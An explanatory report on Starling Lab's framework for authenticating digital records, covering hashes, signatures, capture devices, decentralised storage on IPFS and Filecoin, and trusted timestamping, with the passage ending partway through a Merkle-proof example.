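# Starling Lab's capture, store and verify framework for authenticating digital records

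## What the framework is for and the ideas it rests on

Starling Lab is a research centre at Stanford University and the University of Southern California (USC) that tests ways of showing where a digital record came from and whether anyone has altered it since. It works mainly with journalists, lawyers and historians, on records that include photographs, videos, web pages and recorded testimony. The lab calls its method the Starling Framework and sums it up as "capture, store, verify".

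### The lab and its funders

According to Starling Lab's *About Us* page, the research began in October 2018 as a joint project of Stanford's Department of Electrical Engineering and the USC Shoah Foundation. The foundation keeps about 55,000 video testimonies from survivors of the Holocaust and other atrocities. It has to preserve them beyond the life of its hardware and defend them against people who deny what the witnesses describe. Jonathan Dotan, the lab's founding director, told VentureBeat in 2021 that hard drives last about five years. The two institutions launched the lab publicly on 10 June 2021 at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology.

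Starling Lab launched with $2 million for staff and fellowships. According to Filecoin's *Starling Lab* (2021), the money came from Protocol Labs, a software company, and the Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web (FFDW), a charity, but in *Announcing The Starling Lab* (2023), FFDW counts the whole sum as its own donation. Stanford, USC and two smaller backers, Ampathy and the IOG Research Hub, also support the lab.

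The two launch funders have a stake in what the lab finds. Protocol Labs' projects include IPFS, a peer-to-peer network that finds files by their fingerprints, and Filecoin, a network whose members store other people's data and must keep proving that they hold it. The lab tests both. It also runs its own Filecoin storage node at the USC Digital Repository, with 20 petabytes of space according to Starling Lab's *History Lab*. The support has continued. Filecoin Foundation (2026), FFDW's sister body, lists the lab among the projects it funded in the year to September 2025. Filecoin Foundation's *Unlocking Impact Through Infrastructure* (2025) describes part of the foundation's mission as supporting projects that "demonstrate the practical value of decentralized storage in the real world."

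The lab's sponsors would like its trials to show that decentralised storage works, and the lab and its partners wrote most of the public accounts of those trials. This doesn't make any particular result wrong. Dotan told VentureBeat that the lab was "not committed to one solution", and it has also used Storj, a competing storage network, and several ledgers that Protocol Labs does not run.

The lab's hosts have changed slightly since its launch. Its first faculty directors were Tsachy Weissman, a Stanford electrical engineering professor, and Stephen Smith, then head of the Shoah Foundation, according to the press release reprinted in TMCnet's *USC Shoah Foundation and Stanford University Reveal The Starling Lab* (2021). By March 2025, the lab was "co-anchored" by Stanford's School of Engineering and USC Libraries, with Weissman and the cryptographer Dan Boneh supervising, according to Stanford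 Electrical Engineering's *The Starling Lab for Data Integrity helps to preserve journalistic work* (2025). The lab now also lists Sam Gustman of USC Libraries and Beth Van Schaack of Stanford Law School among its faculty leaders. Basile Simon is its director.

### Evidence for real records instead of a hunt for fakes

Starling Lab's *Authenticated Attributes* (2024) argues that people will not be able to keep spotting AI-generated images by eye, because the tell-tale flaws disappear as generators improve and human eyesight does not get any better. Much of the public advice about these images concerns how to spot them.

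The second weakness of detection is that finding no traces of fakery is weak evidence that a picture is real, and this would remain true even if detectors got much better. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* describes an authentic photograph that Senator Mitch McConnell's office released to end speculation about his health. Some forensic tools found no trace of AI and others reported a low probability of it, but none could prove the picture genuine.

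That gap helps anyone who wants to disown a real recording. Once people know that convincing fakes are easy to make, a person caught on camera can claim the footage is AI-generated, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. Adam Rose, a fellow at the lab, describes several such cases in Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust* (2026). After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, a video surfaced of his earlier encounter with the Department of Homeland Security, and many people replying online insisted it was AI-generated. Rose proposes to "label what's real", starting at the moment of recording.

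The idea predates both the lab and generative AI. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that his human rights organisation WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a software group, began building "proof modes" for cameras about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false. In September 2026 Apple announced a version of the feature for the iPhone 18 Pro.

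Shifting the burden of proof in this way has a drawback, which people at the lab describe differently. *Authenticity by Design*, Starling Lab's statement of principles, warns that a record without authenticity data may still be authentic. Rose expects that once such data becomes normal, its absence "will warn audiences to be skeptical." Few devices or platforms fully support it today, so for now its absence means very little. If Rose is right, though, witnesses who have old phones or who removed their location for safety will start to look suspicious.

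### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

Suppose that on the night of a close local election, a freelance photographer sees two men loading sealed ballot boxes into a white van behind the town hall. She takes one picture with her phone and sends it to a newspaper. By morning the picture is all over social media, and the mayor's office says AI made it.

The basic tool for defending her picture is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The lab uses a hash function called SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct an unknown photograph from its hash, or to create two different files with the same hash.

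Suppose the hash of the ballot-box picture begins 9f3a71c0 (an invented value), and someone makes one pixel on the van's licence plate a slightly lighter grey. No viewer would notice, but the new hash might begin 41d8e6b2, and on average about half of its 256 bits would differ from the old one. The number of differing bits does not indicate the size of the edit. Brightening the whole picture also produces an unrelated hash, as does sending the file to the newspaper through a messaging app that compresses it. A mismatch therefore shows that the files differ, but not that anyone meant harm.

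A hash is only useful if somebody recorded it beforehand somewhere a forger can't reach. The lab's 2024 essay compares the hash to the numbered plastic seal on a lorry. The shipper sends the number separately, because a thief who controlled both the seal and the paperwork could replace them together. Similarly, a newspaper that held the only record of a picture's hash could replace both the picture and the record.

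A digital signature connects the hash to whoever holds a particular secret. The photographer's phone creates two linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign, the phone calculates the hash of the picture and combines it with the private key:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

The newspaper calculates the hash again from the file it received and runs a second procedure, which gives a yes or a no:

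Check(public key, hash of the file, signature)

The check fails if a pixel has changed, or if someone without the private key made up the signature or copied it from a different picture. The newspaper doesn't need to see the private key, but it does need some reason to believe that the public key is hers, since a public key by itself is just a number.

The last idea is the ledger, a shared record that people can add to but nobody can change unnoticed. In a blockchain, the best-known kind, many computers hold copies of the ledger, and entries are added in groups called blocks. Each block contains the hash of the block before it. Anyone who rewrote an old entry would change that block's hash and break the link to the next, and the other copies would expose the change. A printed newspaper can serve a similar purpose. Rose notes that hashes have appeared in the classified advertisements of *The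 New York Times* since at least 1995. Either way, only the hash needs to be public, so the photographer could register hers that night, keep the picture private for a year, and still show that the file existed when she registered the hash.

### Four claims that people confuse

If the ballot-box picture passes every check, a reader might take that to mean any of four things, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

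A matching hash is excellent evidence that a file has not changed since someone hashed it, but it has no bearing on what happened to the file before then. If someone hashes a fake, the fake will still match its hash for as long as nobody alters it.

The mathematics is also strong for the claim that a known key signed the record, but a valid signature shows only that someone used the private key. If a thief has the phone, the thief's pictures pass as well. Linking the key to a particular photographer depends on a person or an organisation vouching for the link.

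A digital record's stated history consists of statements attached to the file, giving the time, the place and the list of edits. A signature shows which key signed these statements and that nobody has altered them since. It can't show that the phone's clock was right, or that the camera was pointed at a real van rather than a picture of one on a screen.

What it appears to show is true. The two men may be election staff taking the boxes to the counting centre, as the rules require. Nothing in the file can show whether they are, so a reporter has to ring the electoral office.

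Starling Lab's *Courses*, which describes the lab's training for journalists, makes this distinction between proving a record authentic and arbitrating what is "true" or "false". The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, likewise warns newsrooms against treating such tools as definitive classifiers of "real" or "fake".

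Others around the project have described it less precisely. Marta Belcher, who chaired FFDW's board, told VentureBeat at the launch that the technology "gives you the ability to verify the truth of a matter." In an early report, the USC Shoah Foundation promised that blockchain storage would mean original files "cannot be copied or faked", though a hash does nothing to prevent copying. Even the lab's own definition of integrity covers data that is "accurate, consistent, and unaltered", but the cryptography can support only "unaltered", by showing that the data has not changed since a given moment.

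### Three parts and five principles

The framework tries to gather evidence for the first three claims and present it to people who can judge the fourth. In the capture step, the photographer's phone hashes and signs the picture as close as possible to the moment she takes it. The device or key that does this is the root of trust, which everything later depends on. In the store step, copies of the picture go to several independent places and its hash goes onto one or more ledgers. In the verify step, an editor or a court checks the hashes and signatures and reads what witnesses and experts have each added and signed. The lab also advised on the early work behind C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed information about origin and edits to a file.

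The framework's steps rest on five principles that the lab calls Authenticity by Design. These are modeled on Privacy by Design, the older doctrine that engineers should build privacy into a system from the start instead of adding it later.

- Integrity: a record should carry a signature and sit in a structure that exposes tampering. If a check fails, the user should get a clear alert explaining why.
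- Privacy: a creator should be able to establish the record's integrity first, under a pseudonym, and disclose the content later, when it is safe. The ballot-box photographer could register her hash without giving her name.
- Verifiability: the evidence should travel inside the file or sit in decentralised systems, in a form that ordinary readers can find and understand.
- Persistence: copies should exist in several independent locations, so that neglect or obsolete equipment in one of them does not destroy the record.
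- Accountability: reputation systems should help people decide whose assessments to rely on, with room for more than one point of view.

Privacy and accountability conflict, because a pseudonym protects the photographer but leaves a newspaper that doesn't know her with no reputation to judge her by. The lab would let her choose when to reveal herself, which helps a year later but does little on the morning after the election. Accountability is also the least developed of the five principles, since it doesn't specify who would run the reputation systems or how they would settle disputes. The closest thing the lab has built is Authenticated Attributes, a database in which people publish signed statements about a file under its hash. In *Hypha at the Starling Lab*, an engineer's account of the work, Cole (2024) looks forward to news organisations each running their own copy, so that readers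 can compare the sources they trust. In October 2024 that was still a plan, and the lab had only just begun using the system on its first real project.

### Old tools in new combinations

Very little of the underlying technology is the lab's own. Starling Lab's *Prototypes* says, "Instead of developing new technologies, we find new ways to implement proven ones." Digital signatures date from the 1970s and timestamping services from 1991. The lab mostly combines existing technologies and writes software to make them work together. One project, an archive of web pages about Californian efforts to treat racism as a public health crisis, used components that other people had built for other purposes. Walker (2023), then on the lab's staff, describes saving the pages in a standard archive format, signing them with the kind of certificate that secure websites use, and registering the hashes on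 three blockchains.

Starling Lab says that the software it writes is open source, meaning that anyone may read and reuse the code, but that many of the tools it connects are proprietary. The press has sometimes overlooked this distinction, as when Fast Company's *Inside Starling Lab* called the framework "entirely open source". The list of main tools below is drawn from Walker (2024), *The Starling Lab Framework*, and from Starling Lab's *Journalism Lab*, which covers the trial with the news agency Reuters.

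| Stage | Tool | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | ProofMode | Signs photos and videos on a phone | Open source |
| Capture | Starling Capture | Android app that records media with sensor data | Open source |
| Capture | Canon camera firmware | Signs photographs inside the camera | Proprietary |
| Capture | Webrecorder and Authsign | Save web pages and sign the copies | Open source |
| Store | Starling Integrity | The lab's pipeline for processing and registering files | Open source |
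| Store | IPFS and Filecoin | Distributed storage | Open source |
| Store | OpenTimestamps | Shows that a file existed by a certain time | Open source |
| Store | ProvenDB | Database that records its contents on a ledger | Proprietary |
| Verify | Authenticated Attributes | Signed statements about a file | Open source |
| Verify | C2PA | Format for origin and edit history | Open standard |
| Verify | Fotoware | Photo management system for newsrooms | Proprietary |

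Whether a tool is open source matters most at the capture stage. An outside expert can read ProofMode's code to see what it signs and when. With a proprietary camera, the expert can check the signature but has to trust the manufacturer's account of how the camera produced it.

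## Capture: signing a record when it is made

A signature cannot show what happened to a file before it was signed. Every later check therefore relies on the root of trust, which is the first device, key or person in the chain.

The lab wants the root of trust as close as possible to the camera's sensor, the chip that turns light into numbers. On a phone, those numbers pass through image-processing software, the operating system and an app before they become a saved photograph, and someone could replace the picture at any of these stages. If the phone signs earlier, a newspaper has to trust fewer stages. Starling Lab's *Secure Enclave Signing* describes the ideal as a cryptographic processor inside the camera that never reveals its keys and signs only data arriving along a fixed path. Hiding the keys stops a forger from signing pictures on another machine, and the fixed path stops the forger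 from getting the real camera to sign a fake. Few professional cameras had such a processor, so the lab's trials used setups that fell short of this ideal.

| Design | Where the key sits | What the device signs | What a checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTC Exodus 1 phone (2021) | Protected part of the phone's main chip | Hash of the photo and sensor readings | The chip, plus the app and Android, which handle the photo first |
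| Signal app with ProofMode (2022–23) | In software, made by the app | Photo, location, time and nearby cell towers | The app and the whole phone |
| Canon EOS R3 prototype (2023) | Camera firmware, written at the factory | One hash over pixels and metadata | Canon's firmware and its handling of the keys |

### A phone at the 2021 inauguration

The 78 Days project with Reuters covered the period from the November 2020 US presidential election to the inauguration. On inauguration day, Reuters photographer Brendan McDermid took pictures with an HTC Exodus 1, a phone better known as a cryptocurrency wallet. Numbers Protocol, a start-up in Taipei, had built the capture app on ProofMode's code.

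According to Starling Lab, the app combined each photo with the time, the location and other sensor readings, and hashed the whole set. HTC's firmware then signed the hash inside the secure enclave, a protected part of the Qualcomm chip that works separately from Android. The phone sent the result straight to Reuters' photo management system.

The enclave made the key hard to steal, but the app calculated the hash outside the enclave. Someone who controlled the phone's Android system could in principle have altered the picture before the app hashed it, then had the enclave sign the hash of the altered version. The lab didn't test how hard this would be. It describes 78 Days as a study of how the systems worked together, and nobody ran penetration tests on the hand-offs between them.

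The lab describes signing at capture only on the final day of the 78 Days project. On the evenings after the election, the Reuters photo editor Kevin Coombs pulled pictures from the newswire and registered them, so the evidence for those pictures begins with him rather than with the photographer. The lab's accounts of the equipment conflict. In a later account, the lab says the project connected a professional camera to a phone over Wi-Fi, but the project's write-up says there wasn't time for that and the team used only phone cameras.

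### Schools in Kharkiv

The second design did not need a special phone. In 2022 and 2023, the lab and the Guardian Project built ProofMode into a modified version of the encrypted messaging app Signal. Starling Lab's *ProofMode Authentication* explains that when someone took a picture in the app, the app generated a pair of keys in OpenPGP, a long-established signing format. It used the private key to sign the picture along with the location, the time and details of nearby cell towers, and registered the hash automatically.

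Sending the picture also triggered a tiny payment in MobileCoin, a cryptocurrency, with the first 16 digits of the hash in the payment's memo. The recipient could compare these with the file that arrived. A SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 digits, so the memo held a quarter of it. That is enough to detect a damaged file, but it protects less well against forgery than the full hash. Both people could see the time and place in the conversation without opening a separate tool.

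Local photographers used the app in Project Dokaz (the name means "proof"), which the lab launched after the shelling of schools in Kharkiv. They photographed schools at regular intervals to show that soldiers were not using them, since a school can lose its legal protection if the military uses it. According to the lab, the pictures confirmed that the military had not taken over the schools. The pictures can support that claim only for the parts of each school they show, at the times they were taken. More frequent visits would leave less time for soldiers to come and go unseen, but signing the pictures cannot show what happened between visits.

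This design keeps the key in software, so a checker has to trust more of the phone than with the HTC design, but almost anyone can use it. In *Creating the First Cryptographic Archive for a War Crimes Investigation*, Rose describes hiring a freelancer in Serbia at a few days' notice to photograph a suspected war criminal who was performing as a DJ. The freelancer wanted to stay anonymous, and nobody on the team knew him. He installed the ordinary ProofMode app for free, looked like any other partygoer with a phone, and uploaded the signed pictures from his car. A prototype camera would have been useless there, even if the lab could have got one to him in time.

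### A Canon prototype in eastern Ukraine

For the third design, Canon, Reuters and the lab spent three years modifying the firmware (the built-in software) of the Canon EOS R3, a professional camera. Violeta Santos Moura used one of the six prototypes in eastern Ukraine in March and April 2023. Simon, in *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire*, sets out how it worked:

1. At the factory, Canon wrote a different private key into each camera's firmware.
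2. When Moura pressed the shutter, the camera recorded the time, date and location and calculated a single hash from the pixels and the metadata.
3. The camera signed the hash before writing anything to the memory card.
4. It added the signature to the end of the JPEG file and sent the file over Wi-Fi to Reuters' server.
5. The lab's server downloaded a copy and checked the signature against the list of known public keys.

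A JPEG ends with a fixed two-byte marker, and most image viewers ignore whatever follows it. Canon's signature came after this marker, so the pictures opened normally, but only software written for Canon's custom scheme could check the signature. Programs that save a new copy of a picture also often discard the extra bytes, including the signature. Reuters' photo system rewrote the metadata of every file it took in, which changed the hash, so the lab had to secure the original first.

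The camera could sign only individual shots. It couldn't sign bursts, which photographers use when events move quickly, or video, whose much larger files would have needed further engineering. A front-line photographer would miss both. Still, the camera removed the need for a phone and for the unreliable Wi-Fi link between the two. That link had also prevented the photographer from uploading pictures while connected.

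### How capture can go wrong

Suppose somebody wants to fake the ballot-box picture, or to discredit the woman who took the real one.

A forger could use a rooted phone, which gives him full control of the operating system. He could stage a scene in his garage and make the phone report the coordinates of the town hall. The app would then produce a valid signature for the false location. Starling Lab acknowledges that someone with a rooted phone can manipulate every kind of metadata, even when the phone signs in hardware. Recording extra readings, such as nearby cell towers, helps a little because the forger has to make them all agree, but an editor would do better to compare the picture with the actual street.

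He could also generate the scene with AI, display it on a good screen and photograph the screen. All three of the lab's designs would sign the result without malfunctioning, since the sensor did record those pixels. Software can look for signs of a screen, such as unusual patterns or a flat scene, but it can only estimate how likely one is, which is the weakness of detection that the lab set out to avoid.

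A stolen key does the most damage when the thief can copy it. A forger who copied a ProofMode key could sign pictures on any computer without the photographer noticing, whereas he would normally need the phone itself to sign with a key in a secure enclave. The Canon prototype kept its key in firmware, so the key's safety depended on how hard the firmware was to read, though a leak would have exposed only one of the six cameras. Whoever vouches for a stolen key can revoke it, but this also casts doubt on genuine pictures signed before the theft, unless a trusted timestamp shows when they were signed.

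An accurate signed location is useful to an editor, but it can also endanger the photographer and the people in the picture by helping others find them. If someone removes the location from the metadata of a file from the Canon prototype, the file no longer matches its signature. For the Ukraine pictures, the team kept most of the contextual data sealed and published only two photographs. After 78 Days, the lab believed that photographers need "absolute control" over what metadata goes into their images.

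### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera. Through Nikon's cloud service, users installed a certificate, a document in which the company vouched for the camera's key. Within about a week Nikon confirmed a serious flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered.

The problem was the camera's multiple exposure mode, which merges several pictures into one. Horshack first used it to obtain a valid signature on a picture from a camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he then generated an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw file format and inserted it into a file from a second Z6 III. In multiple exposure mode, his certified camera signed an exact digital copy of the AI image, without his having to photograph a screen. The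 signing key stayed secret, but the camera failed the lab's other condition because it signed data that had not come from its own sensor.

Nikon suspended the service and withdrew every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers also lost their proof. The withdrawal did not fully work, because a camera could continue signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud, and the common checking tools did not look for withdrawn certificates by default. When Horshack enabled that check, his fakes failed it.

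The service was still disabled a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Nikon released new firmware for the camera in October 2026, but the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) includes no repair to the signing function.

### Signing in phones and cameras on sale

The lab had to borrow modified hardware for its trials, but people can now buy devices that do a similar job. In May 2026, Canon began selling news organisations a C2PA signing system for two of its professional cameras, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026). Reuters tested it before the launch. Canon notes that the capture time comes from the camera's clock and may not be exact.

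Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, signs C2PA data from its standard camera app. The phone makes and stores its keys in a separate security chip, and Google (2025) says the app has reached the current highest security level in C2PA's conformance programme. Before it certifies a key, Google checks that the request comes from genuine hardware and a genuine app, which should make a rooted phone much less useful to a forger. Unlike the Canon prototype, which used a fixed key, the phone uses a new key for each picture. Red Hot Cyber explains that this prevents anyone from using the keys to work out which pictures came from the same person.

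Apple's Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, signs pictures closer to the sensor. In its technical paper, Apple (2026) argues that earlier systems sign too late, after the phone has processed the picture, so an attacker could inject false pixels between the sensor and the software. Apple was promoting a rival product, but the lab makes the same point about the root of trust.

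In Apple's design, the sensor restarts in a special mode and signs the raw pixels before they leave the sensor. Gregory explains that each sensor generates its own private key in the factory and never releases it. The phone's security chip signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom. The resulting "digital negative" stays on the phone until the photographer chooses to develop it. Apple's servers then check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign the picture with a signature shared by all Reference Images. Apple says nobody at the company can see the picture during this process.

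Instead of relying on its own clock, the phone collects a signed time from Apple every 15 minutes on average, and another after the picture. The signed times before and after the picture set the earliest and latest it could have been taken. If the ballot-box photographer had a good connection, she might be able to show that she took her picture between 8.40 and 8.49, before the polls closed at nine. If she had no signal from six until midnight, the window would be six hours long, too wide to show whether the men moved the boxes before or after voting ended.

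Apple can also respond to fakes by revoking a single picture or everything from one sensor, and outsiders can't tell which pictures share a sensor. This requires Apple to keep a private record linking pictures to sensors, according to a passage from its paper quoted in Schneier's *Apple's Verified Photography System* (2026). So photographers are anonymous to the public but depend on Apple to protect that record. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that an attacker might compromise a journalist's phone to get all her pictures revoked. Another quoted Apple's warning that a negative shared before development may reveal the phone's serial number, and someone in a hurry could easily make that mistake.

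Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, considers this the most reliable capture method so far and welcomes that it requires neither a name nor a location. His main technical question is about photographed screens. Apple runs a private AI model that looks for sensor data with the wrong physical characteristics, but Apple doesn't say in its paper whether the model also looks for pictures of screens. Capture apps have checked for these for some time. Gregory accepts Apple's reasons for keeping the model secret, since publishing it would help attackers. However, a probability can influence which pictures Apple revokes, even though the signature check itself gives a yes or no, and outsiders can't measure how often the model is wrong.

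Few people will be able to use the feature at first. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) reports launch restrictions in China and the European Union. In Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026), Hany Farid, an image forensics expert, said adoption would take time because people need a new phone and have to choose the mode before taking the picture. Someone who comes across two men with ballot boxes may not think to switch modes first.

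### Records that already exist

Many of the records that journalists and courts need were not signed when they were made. For these records, "capture" means making a careful copy now and signing it.

The lab saves web pages as WACZ files, which package a page's code, text and media so that readers can later click through the page as it was. Walker describes their use in the archive about racism and public health, which covers almost 350 websites. The archiving software hashed each piece of a page, made a list of the hashes, then hashed and signed the list. The lab added its own signature, using a certificate tied to its domain name.

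The people and software that made the copy produce these signatures. The website signs nothing a reader can check later. Rose says Webrecorder, the software behind these archives, provides cryptographic proof that files came from particular servers. By Walker's account, though, the evidence is closer to a signed statement from the archivist, "this is what the server sent me". That can be strong evidence if the archivist is reliable, but it can't rule out that a dishonest archivist changed the page before signing.

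The same limit applies to a much older record in the Rolling Stone investigation that Rose describes. In 1992 Ron Haviv photographed a soldier in Bijeljina, Bosnia, swinging his boot over civilians who were later found dead. The commander of the soldier's unit denied what the picture showed, and in 2014 people circulated it with a false caption blaming a Ukrainian soldier. To archive the original slides, the team photographed them with a Canon camera connected to an HTC Exodus 1, which hashed and signed each new photograph in its secure enclave.

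Technically, the forger with the screen does the same thing when he points a signing camera at an existing picture. The signature shows that the equipment photographed a slide some thirty years after the event, but not where the slide had been since 1992 or whether anyone had altered it. The team therefore recorded Haviv on video identifying the slides as his originals, which makes him the root of trust for those thirty years. A sceptic who doubts him can check the picture as *Time* magazine printed it in 1992. An old library copy is better evidence of what the picture looked like then than any signature from the phone.

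## Store: keeping the file and registering its fingerprint

Storing a picture involves two jobs, which people usually confuse when they talk about "storing a picture on a blockchain". Somebody has to keep the picture itself, so that people can still open it in thirty years, and somebody has to record its hash in a place where later changes would show. The ballot-box photographer needs both. If she loses every copy of the picture, there will be nothing to compare with the 64-character hash on the ledger. Even if she keeps copies, she will struggle to show that the picture is the one she took on election night unless she registered its hash.

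The 78 Days project used different systems for these jobs. Starling Lab put sets of photos on Filecoin for long-term storage. Filecoin's main network had been running for only 19 days when the uploads began. The lab put the photos chosen for its website on IPFS, where readers could fetch them quickly. It recorded captions, bylines and similar information in a private ledger on IBM's cloud, and logged each of those entries on Hedera, a separate ledger that orders and dates them.

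### Finding a file by its content

A content identifier (CID) is derived from a file's data, whereas an ordinary web address gives a location, and whoever controls that location can replace the file. IPFS software cuts a large file into blocks, hashes each block, lists the hashes and then hashes the list. The CID is the final hash plus a short code for the format. It changes if the file changes, as any hash does, but also if the software cuts the same file into blocks of a different size. The CID therefore usually differs from the file's plain SHA-256 hash, and an archive should record both.

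The photographer can calculate the CID on her own laptop before uploading anything. As NFT.Storage's *Working with Content Archives* explains, she can then compare it with the CID the storage service returns, so she doesn't have to trust that the service received the right file.

To open the picture, a reader's software queries the network for computers that hold the data for that CID. It downloads the blocks, hashes each one and rejects any that don't match. Many people instead use a gateway, an ordinary website that fetches IPFS files for them. They have to trust the gateway unless their browser repeats the check.

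IPFS does not require anyone to keep a file. Computers on the network delete old blocks to free up space unless someone has "pinned" them, which means telling the software to keep them. If the photographer pins her picture only on her laptop, it goes offline whenever she closes the lid. If the laptop fails, the CID still identifies the picture, but nobody can supply it.

Many users pay a company to pin their files, but companies sometimes stop offering this service. Infura, for example, scheduled all access to its IPFS service to end on 15 August 2026, and MetaMask's *IPFS* help page told customers to pin their files elsewhere before then. Filecoin's blog post for those customers, *Infura's IPFS Service is Shutting Down August 15, 2026* (2026), explained that links through Infura would break but that files could move to a new provider and keep their CIDs. This is an advantage over ordinary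 web addresses, but only for customers who moved their files in time.

The software behind IPFS has also lost its main maintainers. In *The end of IPFS at Shipyard*, Wood and Schmahmann (2026) announced on 24 August that their company, Shipyard, would stop its IPFS work on 30 September because Protocol Labs, one of Starling Lab's launch funders, was not renewing its funding. Shipyard maintained Kubo, the most widely used IPFS program, and ran the public gateway ipfs.io and the "bootstrap" computers that newcomers contact to join the network. Protocol Labs owns that infrastructure and had to decide its future. Other people can maintain the open-source code, but they will need funding. An archive that relies on IPFS for decades needs a plan for fetching its files without those public services.

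### Filecoin's two proofs

Filecoin adds a contract under which a storage provider agrees to keep certain data for a fixed period. Filecoin uses two proofs to enforce the contract.

The first proof, proof of replication, stops a provider from charging for three copies while keeping one. Before storage begins, the provider puts the data through a slow calculation called sealing, which combines it with the provider's identity to produce a unique encoded copy. The provider then posts a short proof on Filecoin's blockchain that this copy contains the agreed data. Because sealing is so slow, the provider can't keep one original and quickly make the other copies whenever someone checks.

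Proof of spacetime shows that the provider still has the sealed copy. Each day the network checks randomly chosen positions in the copy rather than every byte. Fast Company Middle East therefore slightly overstates what one day's proof shows when it says that a provider can complete the daily calculation only if it holds every piece of the data. Suppose a provider has lost 1% of a sealed copy and the network checks ten positions a day. The provider has about a 90% chance of passing on any one day (0.99 to the power of 10), but only about a 5% chance of passing every day for a month. A provider that fails loses some of the money it put down as security.

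These proofs are strong evidence that a provider holds particular bytes during the contract, but they don't show that anyone can get the bytes back quickly. Turning a sealed copy back into ordinary files can take hours, and a provider could pass every check and still be slow or unwilling to hand the data over. When the contract ends, the provider is free to delete its copy, so an archive has to keep renewing its contracts.

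Funding for the storage is also uncertain. Filecoin pays providers in its own cryptocurrency, and Dotan estimated around 2022 that these rewards could cover about 20 years of storage for the Shoah Foundation's archive. Fast Company Middle East noted that the estimate depended on the currency's price, then about $19.

### One node at one university

Starling Lab's Filecoin node at USC has a capacity of 22 petabytes according to the lab's *Distributed Storage*, or 20 according to the lab's history page. *Distributed Storage* also states that the lab's work with the Shoah Foundation "permanently preserves" the foundation's 55,000 testimonies, but according to the history page, the node's first collections include "parts of" the foundation's archive.

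The lab's other figures fit the smaller claim better. Starling Lab's *Finding Your Files in Decentralized Storage Just Got Easier* reports more than 1.2 pebibytes (about 1.35 petabytes) of private archives on the node, or about 6% of its capacity. Fast Company Middle East puts the foundation's whole archive at 5 petabytes. Unless the node also holds a lot of material not counted in the 1.2 pebibytes, it can't contain the whole archive at full quality, though it might hold a compressed version.

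A single node is not very decentralised, however much data it holds. It relies on USC's budget, staff and buildings, and is subject to one country's courts. Filecoin's proofs would reveal that the node had lost a file, but they wouldn't restore it.

The foundation has protected itself by making other copies. By about 2022 it had stored a low-resolution version of the archive with four Filecoin providers and was uploading a high-resolution version to 20. It also had ordinary backups at data centres around the world and on Microsoft's cloud, and Stephen Smith, then its director, spoke of one copy "buried in the mountains somewhere". The Filecoin copies will last only as long as someone renews the contracts.

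Ordinary cloud storage is also vulnerable to the failure of the company providing it. Smith recalled that the foundation once used a commercial cloud company that went out of business, after which the administrators "just took the machines out, complete with our data". In 2026 an American public television station lost access to 50 terabytes of recordings, covering 70 years, when its storage vendor closed. According to Tom's Hardware's *PBS broadcaster loses access to 50TB of data*, the station sued the data centre holding the recordings to make sure it preserves them. A second copy held by an unrelated company would have helped both organisations more than a better proof from the first company.

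### Looking for one photograph in a bundle

Running the USC node also exposed the more mundane problem of locating individual files. Archivists who send data to Filecoin usually pack many files into a CAR (Content Addressable aRchive) file, which is like an uncompressed zip file in which everything has a CID. Filecoin's proofs apply to the sealed bundles, so an archivist can be certain that a bundle is intact and still not know which bundle contains a particular interview.

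Public indexes can locate public files but not private ones. Starling Lab therefore built the CAR Content Locator, which records which bundle holds each file and which Filecoin contract covers that bundle. The tool can also extract a single file, even when the file's data and the description of its structure are in different bundles. The lab published the code for anyone to use.

The locator needs the databases of another program, Singularity, to find Filecoin contracts. An archive should back up these databases as carefully as the recordings. The locator also needs outside lookup services to check whether a file is available on IPFS. The lab set it up with several public ones, including those of the companies Pinata and Storacha, though users can substitute private ones. When the lab asked how other large organisations track their files, it found that most had built their own methods, so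 an archivist who inherits such a collection may have to learn a system that nobody else uses.

### Proving when a file existed

Anyone can set a computer's clock to last year and save a file. A trusted timestamp is evidence, from a source other than the file's owner, that the file existed by a certain time. It is easier to show that something is no older than a certain time. Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) gives the example of kidnappers who photograph a hostage with that day's newspaper.

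The usual method follows RFC 3161, an internet standard. The photographer's software sends the hash of her picture to a timestamping company, which adds the time, signs the two together and sends back a small file. An editor who trusts the company's honesty, clock and key can rely on that time.

OpenTimestamps replaces the company with the Bitcoin blockchain. Its creator, Peter Todd, wanted timestamps to be free, which rules out a separate Bitcoin transaction for each file, so a server combines many hashes into a Merkle tree. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the new hashes until only one is left. That last hash, the root, goes into a single Bitcoin transaction.

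Suppose the ballot-box picture is one of 1,048,576 files, which is 2 to the power of 20. Each round halves the number of hashes, so the server reaches the root after 20 rounds. To show that her picture was in the tree, the photographer needs only the hash that hers met in each round, known as its sibling. If h is the hash of her picture, s1 to s20 are the siblings and + means joining two hashes end to end, an editor calculates:

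x1 = SHA-256(h + s1)

x2 = SHA-256(x1 + s2)

and so on up to

x20 = SHA-256(x19 + s20)

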